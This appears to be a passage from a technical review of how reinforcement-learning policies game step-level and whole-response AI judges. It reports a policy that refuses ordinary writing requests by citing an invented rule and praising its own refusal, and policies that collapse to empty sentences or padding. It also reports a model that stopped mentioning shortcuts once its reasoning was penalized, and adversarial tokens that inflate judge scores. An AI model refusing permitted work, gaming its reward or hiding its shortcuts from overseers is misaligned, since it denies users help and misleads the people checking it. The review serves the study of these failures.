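A judge of this kind detects a number that contradicts the question. It has less evidence when the text contains no numbers, as in the flat attempt at the pens problem. Even when the judge detects a mismatch, its score may stay steady, because a solution to the wrong problem can look wrong from the first line and score equally low throughout.

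### Searching for text that raises the score

Tiwari and colleagues next searched for added text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The search needs full access to the judge. It starts with a blend of many possible tokens at each added position, improves the blend using the judge's gradients (which show how small changes to the input affect the score), and gradually narrows each blend to one token. The same added tokens had to work on eight flawed solutions to 2024 AIME problems, and the researchers then tested them on eight solutions to 2025 problems that the search had not used.

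| Judge | Added tokens | Score, 2024 problems | Score, 2025 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-1.5B | 0 | 0.237 | 0.305 |
| | 50 | 0.576 | 0.529 |
| | 100 | 0.954 | 0.924 |
| Skywork-7B | 0 | 0.287 | 0.320 |
| | 50 | 0.352 | 0.389 |
| | 100 | 0.346 | 0.377 |
| Qwen judge | 0 | 0.658 | 0.287 |
| | 50 | 0.354 | 0.282 |
| | 100 | 0.437 | 0.245 |

With 100 added tokens, mostly connecting words and formatting common in mathematical writing, the small Skywork judge, Skywork-1.5B, rated flawed solutions as nearly certain to succeed. The larger Skywork judge's scores barely changed. The Qwen judge's score on the 2024 problems was lower with the added tokens than without them. Eight solutions is a small sample, as the gap between the Qwen judge's two starting scores suggests, but the rise for Skywork-1.5B is too large to be explained by the sample size.

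A variance penalty can discourage some attacks that raise a judge's mean score, and it would have made this successful one less attractive. For the Skywork judges, the researchers put the tokens after the solution, so they could raise only the last step's score. Suppose the judge gives four steps 0.237 each, and the added tokens form a fifth step that scores 0.954. The mean rises to 0.38, but the standard deviation rises from 0 to 0.29, so the attack lowers the reward if the penalty's weight λ is above 0.5.

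Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the Qwen judge resisted because they used its lowest step score. To raise that score, the added text has to improve the worst step without pushing another step below it, and here it had to do so in eight solutions at once. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of using the minimum, and Skywork-7B resisted nearly as well without it. The Qwen judge is also a different model with different training, and its added text went before the solution, since text added after the first error could not help.

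*Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison because it uses the mean and the minimum with the same Qwen judge. Shihab and Afrin took correct GSM8K solutions, replaced the final answer with a wrong one and added text such as plausible-looking checks. With the mean, 44 of the altered solutions scored higher than the correct originals, by up to 0.294, but only one did with the minimum. On the harder MATH-500 problems, 41 scored higher with the mean and 19 with the minimum, but the largest gain was 0.232 with the mean and 0.020 with the minimum. In a control experiment, every successful alteration involved padding, and the padding didn't need to sound persuasive.

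If $k$ steps have a mean score of $\bar c$, adding $m$ steps with a mean score of $\bar u$ changes the overall mean by $\frac{m}{k+m}(\bar u-\bar c)$. Padding therefore raises the mean when $\bar u > \bar c$, but it can't raise the minimum, because the lowest-scoring step is still there.

Variance lacks this protection. If the original steps have variance $v$ and the added ones have variance $w$, the new variance is

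$$\frac{kv+mw}{k+m}+\frac{km}{(k+m)^2}\,(\bar u-\bar c)^2$$

Padding that scores close to the existing average makes the second term almost zero and dilutes the first. The table applies several edits to the wrong attempt at the pens problem, with hypothetical scores:

| Edit | Mean | Minimum | Variance | Squared changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (0.6, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.375 | 0.3 | 0.017 | 0.09 |
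| Four added steps, each scored 0.9 | 0.638 | 0.3 | 0.077 | 0.45 |
| Four added steps, each scored 0.4 | 0.388 | 0.3 | 0.009 | 0.10 |
| Opening text that lowers the first score to 0.3 | 0.300 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

Impressive padding raises both the mean and the variance of the judge's scores, while dull padding nearly halves the variance. The edit that reduces variance most is an opening that lowers the judge's confidence from the start, which doesn't raise the minimum at all. A policy can reduce variance by pulling the other steps' scores down toward the lowest one, but to raise the minimum it has to improve the lowest score itself. Adding the mean to the reward penalizes pulling scores down but doesn't rule it out.

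Adding steps at the end can only increase the sum of squared changes or leave it unchanged, so in that case it behaves more like the minimum. A step inserted at a drop can lower the sum. For example, adding a step scored 0.45 between the 0.6 and the first 0.3 cuts it from 0.09 to 0.045 if the other scores stay the same. Neither statistic protects against a policy that rewrites the bad step itself, which policies can do during training. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports that using the minimum instead of the sum delayed gaming from training step 25 to step 270 but didn't prevent it.

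### Answers with almost nothing in them

Other attacks need no access to the judge's internals. Zhao, Liu and colleagues discovered one such attack in July 2025, after a training run went wrong (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*). The policy's answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, mostly generic phrases that announce a solution without giving one. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept accepting them, although it was given the correct answer and only had to check whether the response matched it.

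The researchers then tested ten such responses on five sets of questions. Each response was just punctuation, a blank space or a stock opening phrase, so a judge is wrong whenever it accepts one. The table shows the average acceptance rate and the highest rate for any one response on any one set.

| Judge | Average accepted | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
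| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Larger judges weren't consistently safer. Within the Qwen2.5 family, models with 7 to 14 billion parameters had low error rates and judged ordinary answers well, but the error rate rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the 72-billion-parameter model's average error rate from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

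Hiding the question helped more. On GSM8K, the larger model's error rate dropped from 87.6% to zero, perhaps because the model could then only compare the response with the correct answer. On a set of open-ended reasoning questions, the error rate dropped only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Zhao and colleagues also retrained two judges with 20,000 contentless opening sentences labeled as wrong, which brought their average error rates below 1%.

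These judges are from 2024 and 2025, but later work has found the same weakness in others. *Checking the Checkers*, a review from October 2026, describes a search through judges' own likely outputs for tokens that trigger acceptance. The tokens it found pushed error rates above 90% in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. The review treats this as an upper bound, since more realistic additions produced error rates of 27.5% to 58% on Llama-based judges and at most 23% on those based on Qwen and Gemma. Judges that output a score directly resisted simple patterns better than judges that write out a verdict.

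A policy also has to produce a trigger before training can reinforce it. In one set-up in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), if a policy produced triggers from one family in 4% of its responses and the judge accepted about one in ten of those, the policy would earn roughly one false reward per training step.

The shortness of these responses is itself a problem for a smoothness reward. A one-line response receives a single score, so there is no variance and no change between scores. A policy that finds a line the judge accepts therefore gets a high score and the highest possible smoothness. A designer could require a minimum number of steps, but the policy could then repeat the line.

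The most extreme scores come from meaningless text. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model with GRPO and scrambled its output into meaningless strings before a reward model scored them. The reward model, ranked first on a public benchmark, gave GPT-5's answers an average of 17.48 and the optimized gibberish 43.78. Random strings averaged −3.42, so the attacker had to learn which strings scored well. This reward model gives one score to a whole response, so the attack targets only the score's level.

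### Holding the score still

Small edits to otherwise normal solutions are a better guide to what a smoothness reward might encourage. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) made three kinds of edit to 4,687 solutions, about half of which contained a deliberate error. None of the edits changed whether the final answer was right. The table shows how often the judge's score rose by more than 10%.

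| Judge | Redundant steps | Reordered steps | Confident phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 47.6% | 21.5% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 38.8% | 15.1% | 8.1% |
| Math-Shepherd | 22.4% | 32.8% | 6.5% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM | 11.8% | 30.2% | 9.5% |
| RLHFlow-PRM | 1.9% | 1.4% | 2.8% |

RLHFlow's low rates are weak evidence of robustness, because its scores had little connection with correctness in the first place (a correlation of 0.10).

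A judge's scores can also become less informative without rising. Adding redundant steps lowered Math-Shepherd's average score by 0.027, but it also reduced the correlation between scores and correctness from 0.381 to about 0.25. Reordering steps moved Math-Shepherd's scores for flawed solutions up toward those for correct ones, which mostly stayed where they were. A filter for unusual scores caught almost none of the edited solutions, because their scores stayed within the normal range. Scores that fail to fall would be at least as hard to catch this way.

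Admitting doubt can lower a judge's score even when the answer is right. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), Llama-3-8B accepted 95.0% of GPT-4's correct answers, but only 47.8% after researchers added phrases such as "I'm not sure". The 70-billion-parameter version's acceptance rate fell only from 94.8% to 91.8%, and human judges showed no such bias. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reports that assertive wording still shifts judges' verdicts, by 4 to 11 percentage points with a standard prompt and by at most 2 with the most resistant prompt. If a step-by-step judge reacts to doubt the same way, a policy can avoid a lower score by leaving out "wait, that's wrong", and it may leave out the correction too.

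False reassurance in an agent's reasoning can make a judge miss an error it would otherwise catch. In an example from *Gaming the Judge* (2026), an agent booking a hotel selected the wrong date, and Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the attempt as a failure. When researchers rewrote the reasoning so that the agent claimed to have chosen the right date, the judge accepted the attempt, although the recorded actions hadn't changed.

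Some judges' scores stay high without any special wording. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) includes an example of a process reward model, trained only indirectly on final results, that kept giving high scores after a fatal error.

None of these attacks was optimized for a flat score. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) comes closest. It trains a generator to turn a correct step into a wrong one that the judge still accepts, so that the judge can learn from its mistakes. Acceptance depends on a fixed threshold, whereas steadiness depends on the previous score. The judge could still accept a wrong step that lowers its score from 0.95 to 0.55, even though that is a large change. If the score was already 0.3 and the wrong step leaves it there, the score is perfectly steady, but the judge rejects the step.

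## What policies learn when trained on a separate judge's scores

Researchers found most of the weaknesses described so far by deliberately editing solutions or searching for text that misleads a judge. Ordinary training can expose the same weaknesses without an attacker, because it reinforces any wording that happens to earn more reward. It exposed the stock opening phrases that Zhao and colleagues tested. The best-documented training runs reward high scores, not steady ones, so each is only partial evidence about a smoothness reward.

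### High scores without correct answers

Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, with GRPO on the 2024 AIME problems. They used the judge's score as the entire reward and the answer key only to track accuracy.

In one run, the judge was Skywork-1.5B, and the reward was its score for the solution's last step. The average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. The policy had learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions. In the other run, the judge was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, and the reward was the lowest score it gave to any step of the solution. The reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero. The policy now answered every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

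The Qwen judge scored that sentence correctly by its own standard, because the sentence contains no wrong step. Using the minimum score also encouraged the policy to stop there. Once the policy has found one sentence with a perfect score, further steps can lower the minimum but never raise it. A penalty on squared changes would favor stopping early for a similar reason.

The empty sentence has only one score, 1.0, so its standard deviation is 0, and the mean minus λ times the standard deviation is as high as possible, whatever λ is. If the researchers had used that formula with the same judge, the empty sentence would still have been the best thing the policy could write. GRPO would not have led the policy away from it either, because once every attempt in a group is the same sentence, all the advantages are zero. A smoothness term would not change this, since the attempts are all equally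 smooth.

But this collapse didn't require a smoothness reward, because the judge gave the empty sentence full marks. By contrast, the flat attempt at the pens problem scored only 0.55 and needed a penalty on movement to beat the repaired attempt. The run is good evidence that a policy can find empty text quickly when that text earns more, but it doesn't measure how much a variance penalty would add to the policy's tendency to produce it.

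The problems were also so hard that accuracy stayed near zero throughout, and the policy rarely wrote a correct solution that training could reinforce. On problems the policy can sometimes solve, correct solutions would at least compete with the empty sentence, although this judge could not score them any higher.

### How much of the gain was style

A policy's reasoning could improve without producing more right answers, particularly on problems this hard. To check whether that had happened, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased solutions that the Skywork-trained policy had written for the 2025 AIME, which it hadn't trained on. The rephrasing was meant to preserve the mathematics, so if the judge was responding to better reasoning, its scores should have stayed about the same.

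| Solutions to the 2025 problems | Skywork-1.5B's mean score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, then rephrased | 0.472 |

Training had raised the mean score by 0.395, and rephrasing removed 0.169 of that, or 43%. The researchers attribute this part of the gain to style.

The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but it isn't necessarily good reasoning, because rephrasing keeps the argument's order and claims. A habit of writing impressive but irrelevant calculations would therefore count as content. The 43% is also uncertain, because the researchers didn't rephrase the untrained policy's solutions for comparison, and some of the drop could come from rephrasing any text. This effect is probably small, since rephrasing ordinary solutions lowered the larger Skywork judge's scores by an average of only 0.02.

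On ordinary solutions, a Skywork judge hardly reacted to wording. On solutions from a policy that had trained against the smaller version, rewording lowered the score eight times as much. The two judges differ in size, which may explain part of the difference, but training also moves a policy toward unusual wordings that its judge does react to. Tests used to choose a judge can miss these wordings if they only use text from an untrained policy.

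The Skywork run is less informative about steadiness than the Qwen run. Only the last score counted, so the earlier scores could vary freely, and the paper doesn't report how much they varied. Under a variance penalty, a solution whose score climbs from 0.1 to 0.8 would do worse than one that starts at 0.8 and stays there. With that penalty, the policy might have learned to write solutions that score high from the first line, or it might have failed to find wording that did.

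### Steps with nothing in them

An older experiment includes the judge's scores for individual empty steps. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that predates GRPO. The policy earned 5 points for a right answer, plus the process reward model's score for every step, up to 1 point each, with no limit on the number of steps.

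After one pass over the training data, the share of MATH test problems the policy solved fell from 24.9% to 11.2%. A policy trained only on right answers solved 30.6%. The judge-trained policy's solutions became long lists of very short steps, and the later steps were often single words or emoji. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote headings such as "Understand pattern" and "Plug numbers into formula" without doing what they described. This attempt earned 146.42 points, which takes more than 140 steps.

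The judge gave the first five headings 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.93. Together they were worth 4.78 points, nearly as much as a right answer. Much later in the attempt, the judge gave 0.20 to a step containing an emoji, 0.12 to the step "ready" and 0.13 to the step "nothing". The table shows the mean minus the standard deviation for these scores, with the hypothetical repaired attempt at the pens problem for comparison. The scores come from different judges, so only large differences between the rows mean much.

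| Text | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five empty headings | 0.956 | 0.019 | 0.94 |
| The same headings and the three late steps | 0.654 | 0.391 | 0.26 |
| One introductory sentence, Qwen judge | 1.000 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Repaired attempt at the pens problem | 0.625 | 0.217 | 0.41 |

A reward for steady, high scores would have discouraged the endless repetition, because the late steps lower the mean and raise the standard deviation. But it would still have encouraged the headings, and the policy would do best to write a few and stop. The result would look much like the flat attempt at the pens problem, but with far higher scores.

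Gao and colleagues' training method may explain why their judge scored so generously. They continued each partial solution eight times with a larger model and labeled a step correct if any continuation reached the right answer. An empty heading hardly affects whether the larger model can reach that answer, so it tends to get the same label as the text before it. A judge trained on such labels would tend to learn to keep its score steady when the policy writes nothing of substance. The Qwen judge gives similar scores for a different reason, which is that an empty step can't be wrong. The scores don't always stay steady, though, as the low scores for the late fragments show.

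The total is huge because the scores are added up, and taking their mean would avoid this. The mean minus the standard deviation can differ by at most about 1.2 between two attempts, so a right answer worth 5 points would always outweigh it. As with a small λ, this gives no protection on problems where every attempt fails.

Gao and colleagues also tried normalizing the judge's scores, much as DeepSeekMath does. Accuracy was still 29.7% after the second pass over the data, close to the result from rewarding right answers alone, but it had fallen to 12.4% after the fifth. The method would have seemed harmless to anyone who stopped after two passes. Their two proposed remedies instead limit the total reward an attempt can earn.

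Other researchers have since seen policies change the number of steps in both directions. In one example in *Stop Summation*, adding up the step scores made a policy write only its preliminary thoughts about a problem, which scored well, and never start on the solution. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes a reward in which the average step score counted for 40% and the judge's overall verdict for 60%. Both the number of steps and the reward rose throughout training. Under a different formula, with no penalty related to the number of steps, the policy's solutions shrank to a single step.

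A variance penalty would reinforce the collapse to a single step and could reinforce the padding. It might discourage another habit that *ScalePRM* reports, in which the policy failed to solve the given problem and then appended a different problem with its solution. The judge gave the whole response 1.0. A judge that scored each step would probably have given the failed part low scores and the appended part high ones, and the variance penalty would lower the reward for that jump.

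Repetition also occurs outside mathematics and in newer models. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained to write critiques and rewarded when they resembled critiques written by people. Late in training, it wrote the same critique again and again. The reward for its critiques rose while the reward for its final verdicts fell, and the researchers had to instruct the model that compared the critiques to check for repetition first.

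### Refusals that a stronger judge approved

All of these judges were small or narrowly trained, so a better judge might solve the problem. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this on a broad mix of user requests, including requests for essays, which can't be graded with an answer key. They used gpt-oss-120b, a large open reasoning model, as their standard of quality and had it score responses from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict its scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first.

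Three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters trained on the smaller judges' scores for up to 1,200 steps. Most ended up with nearly the highest possible score from their own judge. Whether gpt-oss-120b also scored them highly depended on which judge's scores they had trained on. The table shows agreement on a fixed set of responses, where 100 is perfect.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | High scores from gpt-oss-120b at the end? |
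|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | No |
| 14B, no reasoning, with criteria written by gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | No |
| 8B, reasoning, not trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 86.0 | No |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 89.3 | Yes |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 85.9 | Yes |

Agreement on fixed responses predicted training results poorly. The judge with the highest agreement failed, while a judge with nearly the lowest appeared to succeed. Training went better when the judge reasoned for longer. Gaming was more severe with a judge that averaged 43 tokens of reasoning than with one that averaged 200, and policies trained with either scored lower than those trained with a judge that averaged 982.

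Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 responses from the Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, and all of them used the same routine. In one example, a user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The policy refused, citing a platform rule against writing text. It then added a line marking the end of the response, followed by a note praising the refusal as correct and helpful. Finally, it made up a rule that prohibited exactly this request and wrote that the refusal complied with it.

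This routine earned high scores from gpt-oss-120b, although the judge's instructions contained rules against such tricks. The researchers rewrote the instructions several times to target this one, but it still worked. It also worked on GPT-4.1, which judges Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark that compares a model's responses with those of a reference model. The policy won about 90% of the creative writing comparisons, more than Gemini 2.5 or o4-mini. On the benchmark's harder prompts it won only 39%, but a version trained with a judge that compares two responses won 86%. The policies built on the two Qwen models didn't do as well on the benchmark, so success also depended on the starting model.

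Training on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning may have given the small judges the same blind spots as the large one, so a policy that learned to mislead one would also mislead the other. The experiments don't test this explanation directly. If it is right, a second judge that learned from the first, or from the same source, provides only a weak check on a policy's steady scores.

The routine also took a long time to appear. The policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly at first, then sharply after 700 to 1,000 training steps. Tiwari and colleagues' policy needed fewer than 100 steps to reach its one sentence. A smoothness experiment that showed no gaming in a few hundred steps would therefore be weak evidence that a longer run would also be free of it.

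These judges gave each response a single score, so there was no confidence trajectory to flatten, and the requests had no checkable steps. But adding text to guide how the judge reads the rest of the response might also work with step scores. A policy trained on them could add a note after each step saying that the result was verified, much like the false reassurance in the hotel-booking example. Such a note would only have to stop the score from falling to keep it steady.

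### When a penalty falls on what the model writes

A smoothness reward can also penalize sentences that a human reader would want to see, such as "wait, 12 × 8 isn't 86". An accident at Google gives some idea of what a policy may do when training penalizes its written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking also reached the model's reasoning.

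Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent over the course of training, while features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which supports the view that pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in mentions.

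The 61% fall makes the change in behavior look larger than it was. If shortcuts rose by 26%, as their signs did, every 100 at the start became 126 at the end. The model didn't mention 46 of these, up from 11, but the number it did mention fell only from 89 to 80. The model wrote much less about its shortcuts but didn't take fewer.

A penalty on visible doubt could have a similar effect. In the pens problem, the policy can avoid a drop in the judge's score by getting 12 × 8 right, or by writing 86 without expressing doubt. Leaving out the doubt is probably easier to learn, since it takes only a change in wording rather than better arithmetic. Judges that mark down expressions of doubt would encourage the policy to leave them out even when the answer is right. The text would then look more confident, and a person checking it would lose the most obvious sign of where it might be wrong.

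But the comparison is weak in several ways. Shortcuts earn reward, so the reward in Google's run favored taking them even as the model stopped mentioning them. A multiplication error earns nothing by itself, and if the reward includes a check of the final answer, the policy loses that part of the reward when it leaves the error in place.

The penalties also respond to different things. A policy can avoid the penalty on its reasoning by no longer writing about a shortcut. A smoothness reward depends on the judge's score, and a competent judge lowers its score for an uncorrected 86 whether or not the policy expresses doubt. Whether hiding a mistake increases the policy's reward therefore depends on how often the judge misses mistakes, a factor with no counterpart in the accident.

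Unlike admitting a shortcut, correcting a mistake also helps the policy reach the right answer. To get to 81, the policy has to replace 86 with 96 somewhere in its text. A policy rewarded for both steadiness and right answers might therefore keep its corrections but make them less visible, for instance by putting the mistake and the correction in the same sentence. Google's run was also small and not part of any production model, so the size of its effect can't be used to predict how often a policy would hide its doubts under a smoothness reward.

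## What happens when the policy is its own judge

Training can't change a frozen judge, so a policy can raise or steady that judge's scores only by writing different text. CoVo and several other methods instead read confidence from the policy's own probabilities, so every update changes the judge as well as the text.

Suppose the policy works on the pens problem, writes that 12 × 8 is 86 and subtracts 15. At that point it gives 71 a probability of 0.5. If the attempt earns an above-average reward, training makes its tokens more likely, including the 71. The next time the policy writes the same text, it may give 71 a probability of 0.7, although the reasoning is the same and the answer is still wrong. The algorithm treats each reward as a fixed number, so the extra confidence is a side effect of making rewarded text more likely.

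### How confidence feeds on itself

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, March 2026) analyzes training that rewards a policy using only its own outputs and probabilities. The argument starts with majority voting, which gives a reward of 1 to attempts with the most common answer and 0 to the rest.

Suppose each round of training maximizes the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the policy at the start of the round. The best policy then multiplies the probability of every attempt by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its reward, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the most common answer had a total probability of $p$, its new probability is

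$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

For example, let β be 1, and let the policy answer 71 in 40% of attempts at the pens problem and 81, the correct answer, in 35%. The share of 71 is 64% after one round, 83% after two, and 99% after five, when the share of 81 has fallen to 0.6%. If the policy had started with 81 at 40%, the same calculation would have taken 81 to 99%, because the calculation doesn't depend on which answer is correct. He and colleagues call this process *sharpening*, because it concentrates the policy on the answer it already gave most often. In the limit, the policy writes only attempts that reach that answer, in the same relative proportions as before.

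Real training moves only part of the way in each round. The proof therefore assumes that the most common answer never changes and that every update makes some progress. He et al. checked both assumptions by training on four problems separately, with 1,024 attempts per step. On each problem, the most common answer stayed the same throughout, and its share rose from between 6.6% and 15.1% at the start to at least 98.5% after 50 steps.

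They also trained a model separately on each of 25 problems with a different reward, the average log-probability of the attempt's tokens. The model's most likely answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became surer of the answer it already favored, whether right or wrong.

The paper's abstract extends the conclusion to all rewards that increase with the policy's confidence in its output, but He and colleagues prove it only for majority voting and sketch a proof for the rest. They list CoVo among the methods that reward agreement between attempts, but they don't fit it into their general formula. The majority-vote proof doesn't directly apply to it either, because CoVo can reward a rare answer more than a common one. A similar loop is still plausible, because rewarding attempts that end in 71 makes 71 more likely after each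 of their steps, which raises their consistency and therefore their next reward.

### Accuracy rises, then falls

To study the effects of long training, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems with GRPO. At first, training with majority-vote rewards matched or beat training with the true answers on three sets of competition problems. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

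They then varied the sampling temperature, the number of attempts per problem, how many attempts went into each update, and the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. The collapse came sooner with more attempts per problem, even though more attempts should make the vote more reliable. It came within 180 steps with 32 attempts and within 220 steps with 16, while runs with eight or fewer lasted a full pass over the data. The penalty delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. Even with the most stable settings combined, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes.

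The same model declined in different ways under different rewards. He and colleagues compared five, each with its own tuned settings:

| Reward | What it favors | How training went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | The most common answer | Slow decline, no collapse within one pass |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from uniform | Slow decline, no collapse within one pass |
| Probability | A high product of all token probabilities | Very short answers |
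| Token-level entropy | Low average uncertainty per token | Repetition |
| Trajectory-level entropy | High average log-probability per token | Repetition |

Multiplying token probabilities favors short answers. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 20 tokens has a probability of 0.12, and one of 200 tokens has a probability below one in a billion. Averaging over tokens removes that advantage but encourages padding. Suppose 100 tokens of real work have an average entropy of 0.5. If the policy adds 400 repeated tokens with an average entropy of 0.01, the overall average falls to 0.11.

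CoVo was not among the five rewards tested, so these runs don't show whether or how it collapses. None of the five measures how confidence changes from step to step.

Collapse is inevitable, according to He and colleagues, but its timing depended so much on the model that this is hard to establish. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained on a stronger reasoning model's output didn't collapse during its run, though it might have in a longer one. Its majority-vote reward still agreed with the true reward on more than 80% of attempts.

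### CoVo's claim to last longer

Zhang and colleagues say that CoVo resists this kind of failure. They followed Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct through training and report that CoVo's reward remained accurate and was more stable than a majority-vote reward. They also prove, much as He and colleagues do, that majority voting drives a policy toward its most likely answer even when that answer is wrong.

The direct comparison is the best evidence for the claim, since both rewards trained the same model. But it covers only one model and a single pass over the data, and Zhang and colleagues don't report a longer run. In the other study, majority voting with good settings also worked for one pass and failed later. The two studies used different data, learning rates and starting models, so their passes aren't equivalent, but one pass is too short to show that CoVo avoids a late collapse.

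Their final results also make the failure of majority voting look less severe than they describe. They write that its performance collapses as training proceeds, yet the majority-vote version of this model is practically tied with CoVo. Those results may come from a checkpoint before the decline.

When every attempt at a problem is wrong, majority voting rewards the most common error. Zhang and colleagues argue that CoVo may instead give all the wrong attempts the same low reward, so that the policy learns nothing from them. This depends on wrong attempts having low consistency, as they did on average before training. CoVo's protection fails on problems where the policy is confidently wrong from the start, and it would fail on more problems if the policy learned to make wrong attempts look consistent.

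### Stating the answer first

A policy could do that by stating its answer first, since it will then probably favor that answer at every later prefix. The table shows four hypothetical attempts at the pens problem. Each has ten prefixes, numbered from 0 (the question alone), and is the only attempt to reach its answer.

| Attempt | Prefixes that favor a rival | Consistency | Volatility | Linear reward | Vector reward |
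|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works toward 81 and settles on it after six steps | 0 to 5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| Opens with 81, though the question alone favors 71 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Opens with 71, though the question alone favors 81 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Opens with 71, and the question alone favors 71 | None | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

An attempt that states its answer early gets a high reward whether the answer is right or wrong. Its volatility is zero even if the question alone favors a rival answer, because the question alone is prefix 0. If every attempt opens with its answer, consistency differs only by a small advantage for the policy's guess before any reasoning, so the reward again sharpens the policy toward that guess.

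In the extreme case, the policy writes one step and stops, so the question is the only prefix. An attempt with no reasoning then gets the maximum reward if its answer is the policy's first guess, and no reward otherwise.

Two features of CoVo weaken this incentive. First, all attempts with the same answer share one reward. If four attempts end in 71, one with a consistency of 0.9 and three with 0.24, their average consistency is about 0.4, and the attempt that states 71 early earns no more than the other three. The habit would still spread if answers that the policy states early earn more across many problems. Second, the curiosity bonus favors text to which the policy assigns low probability, so it could discourage a stock opening once that opening becomes routine.

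Nobody appears to have tested whether CoVo makes policies answer earlier. A simple test would be to record where each attempt first states its final answer, before and after training.

### Why more problems can make it worse

The sharpening argument treats each problem separately, so it doesn't explain one of the clearest results from He and colleagues, that reward hacking depended on the number of training problems. They trained the same model with majority voting on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, for 600 steps each. Training stayed stable on sets of 128 problems or fewer but led to reward hacking on sets of 512 or more. Training on the smallest set didn't collapse even though the model saw every problem about 600 times.

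Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, published in October, explains this as a race between what the policy learns about each problem and what it learns about all of them together. In the simplest model, each problem has two possible answers, plus and minus. The log-odds of plus on problem $i$ are

$$z_i = u_i + \kappa v$$

where $u_i$ belongs to that problem alone, $v$ is shared by all $N$ problems, and κ sets how strongly $v$ affects them. In a language model, $v$ could stand for a preference for a certain format or for short answers.

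With three attempts per problem and a majority-vote reward, the average push on a problem is

$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

where $p$ is the probability of plus. The push toward the preferred answer is zero when the policy is evenly split, strongest when that answer has a probability of about 0.79, and weaker again above that.

Suppose half the problems lean toward plus and half toward minus, all with confidence below 0.79, and chance moves $v$ slightly toward plus. Confidence rises on the problems that lean toward plus, which strengthens their push on $v$, while it falls on the others and weakens theirs. The total push then favors plus and moves $v$ further in that direction. Above 0.79, greater confidence weakens the push, so the imbalance shrinks.

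The outcome depends on how long the policy takes to settle on an answer to each problem. Each problem's own parameter gets only $1/N$ of the training, but every problem trains the shared parameter v. With more problems, each takes longer to settle, so a small shared bias has more time to grow. In one simulation with κ = 0.1, the threshold was about 536 problems. Below it, the policy settled on whichever answer was already more likely for each problem. Above it, the policy ended up giving the same answer to every problem, the majority-vote reward approached 1, and accuracy fell from 80% to 50%. Doubling κ cuts the threshold to about a fifth, so its closeness to 512 here is a coincidence.

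Ding then tested the explanation by changing a real network. Ding trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to determine whether the first three of six digits have a larger sum than the last three. The training briefly used correct answers, then only the network's own majority votes. The unmodified network often ended up giving the same answer to every input, and this happened more often when there were more training problems.

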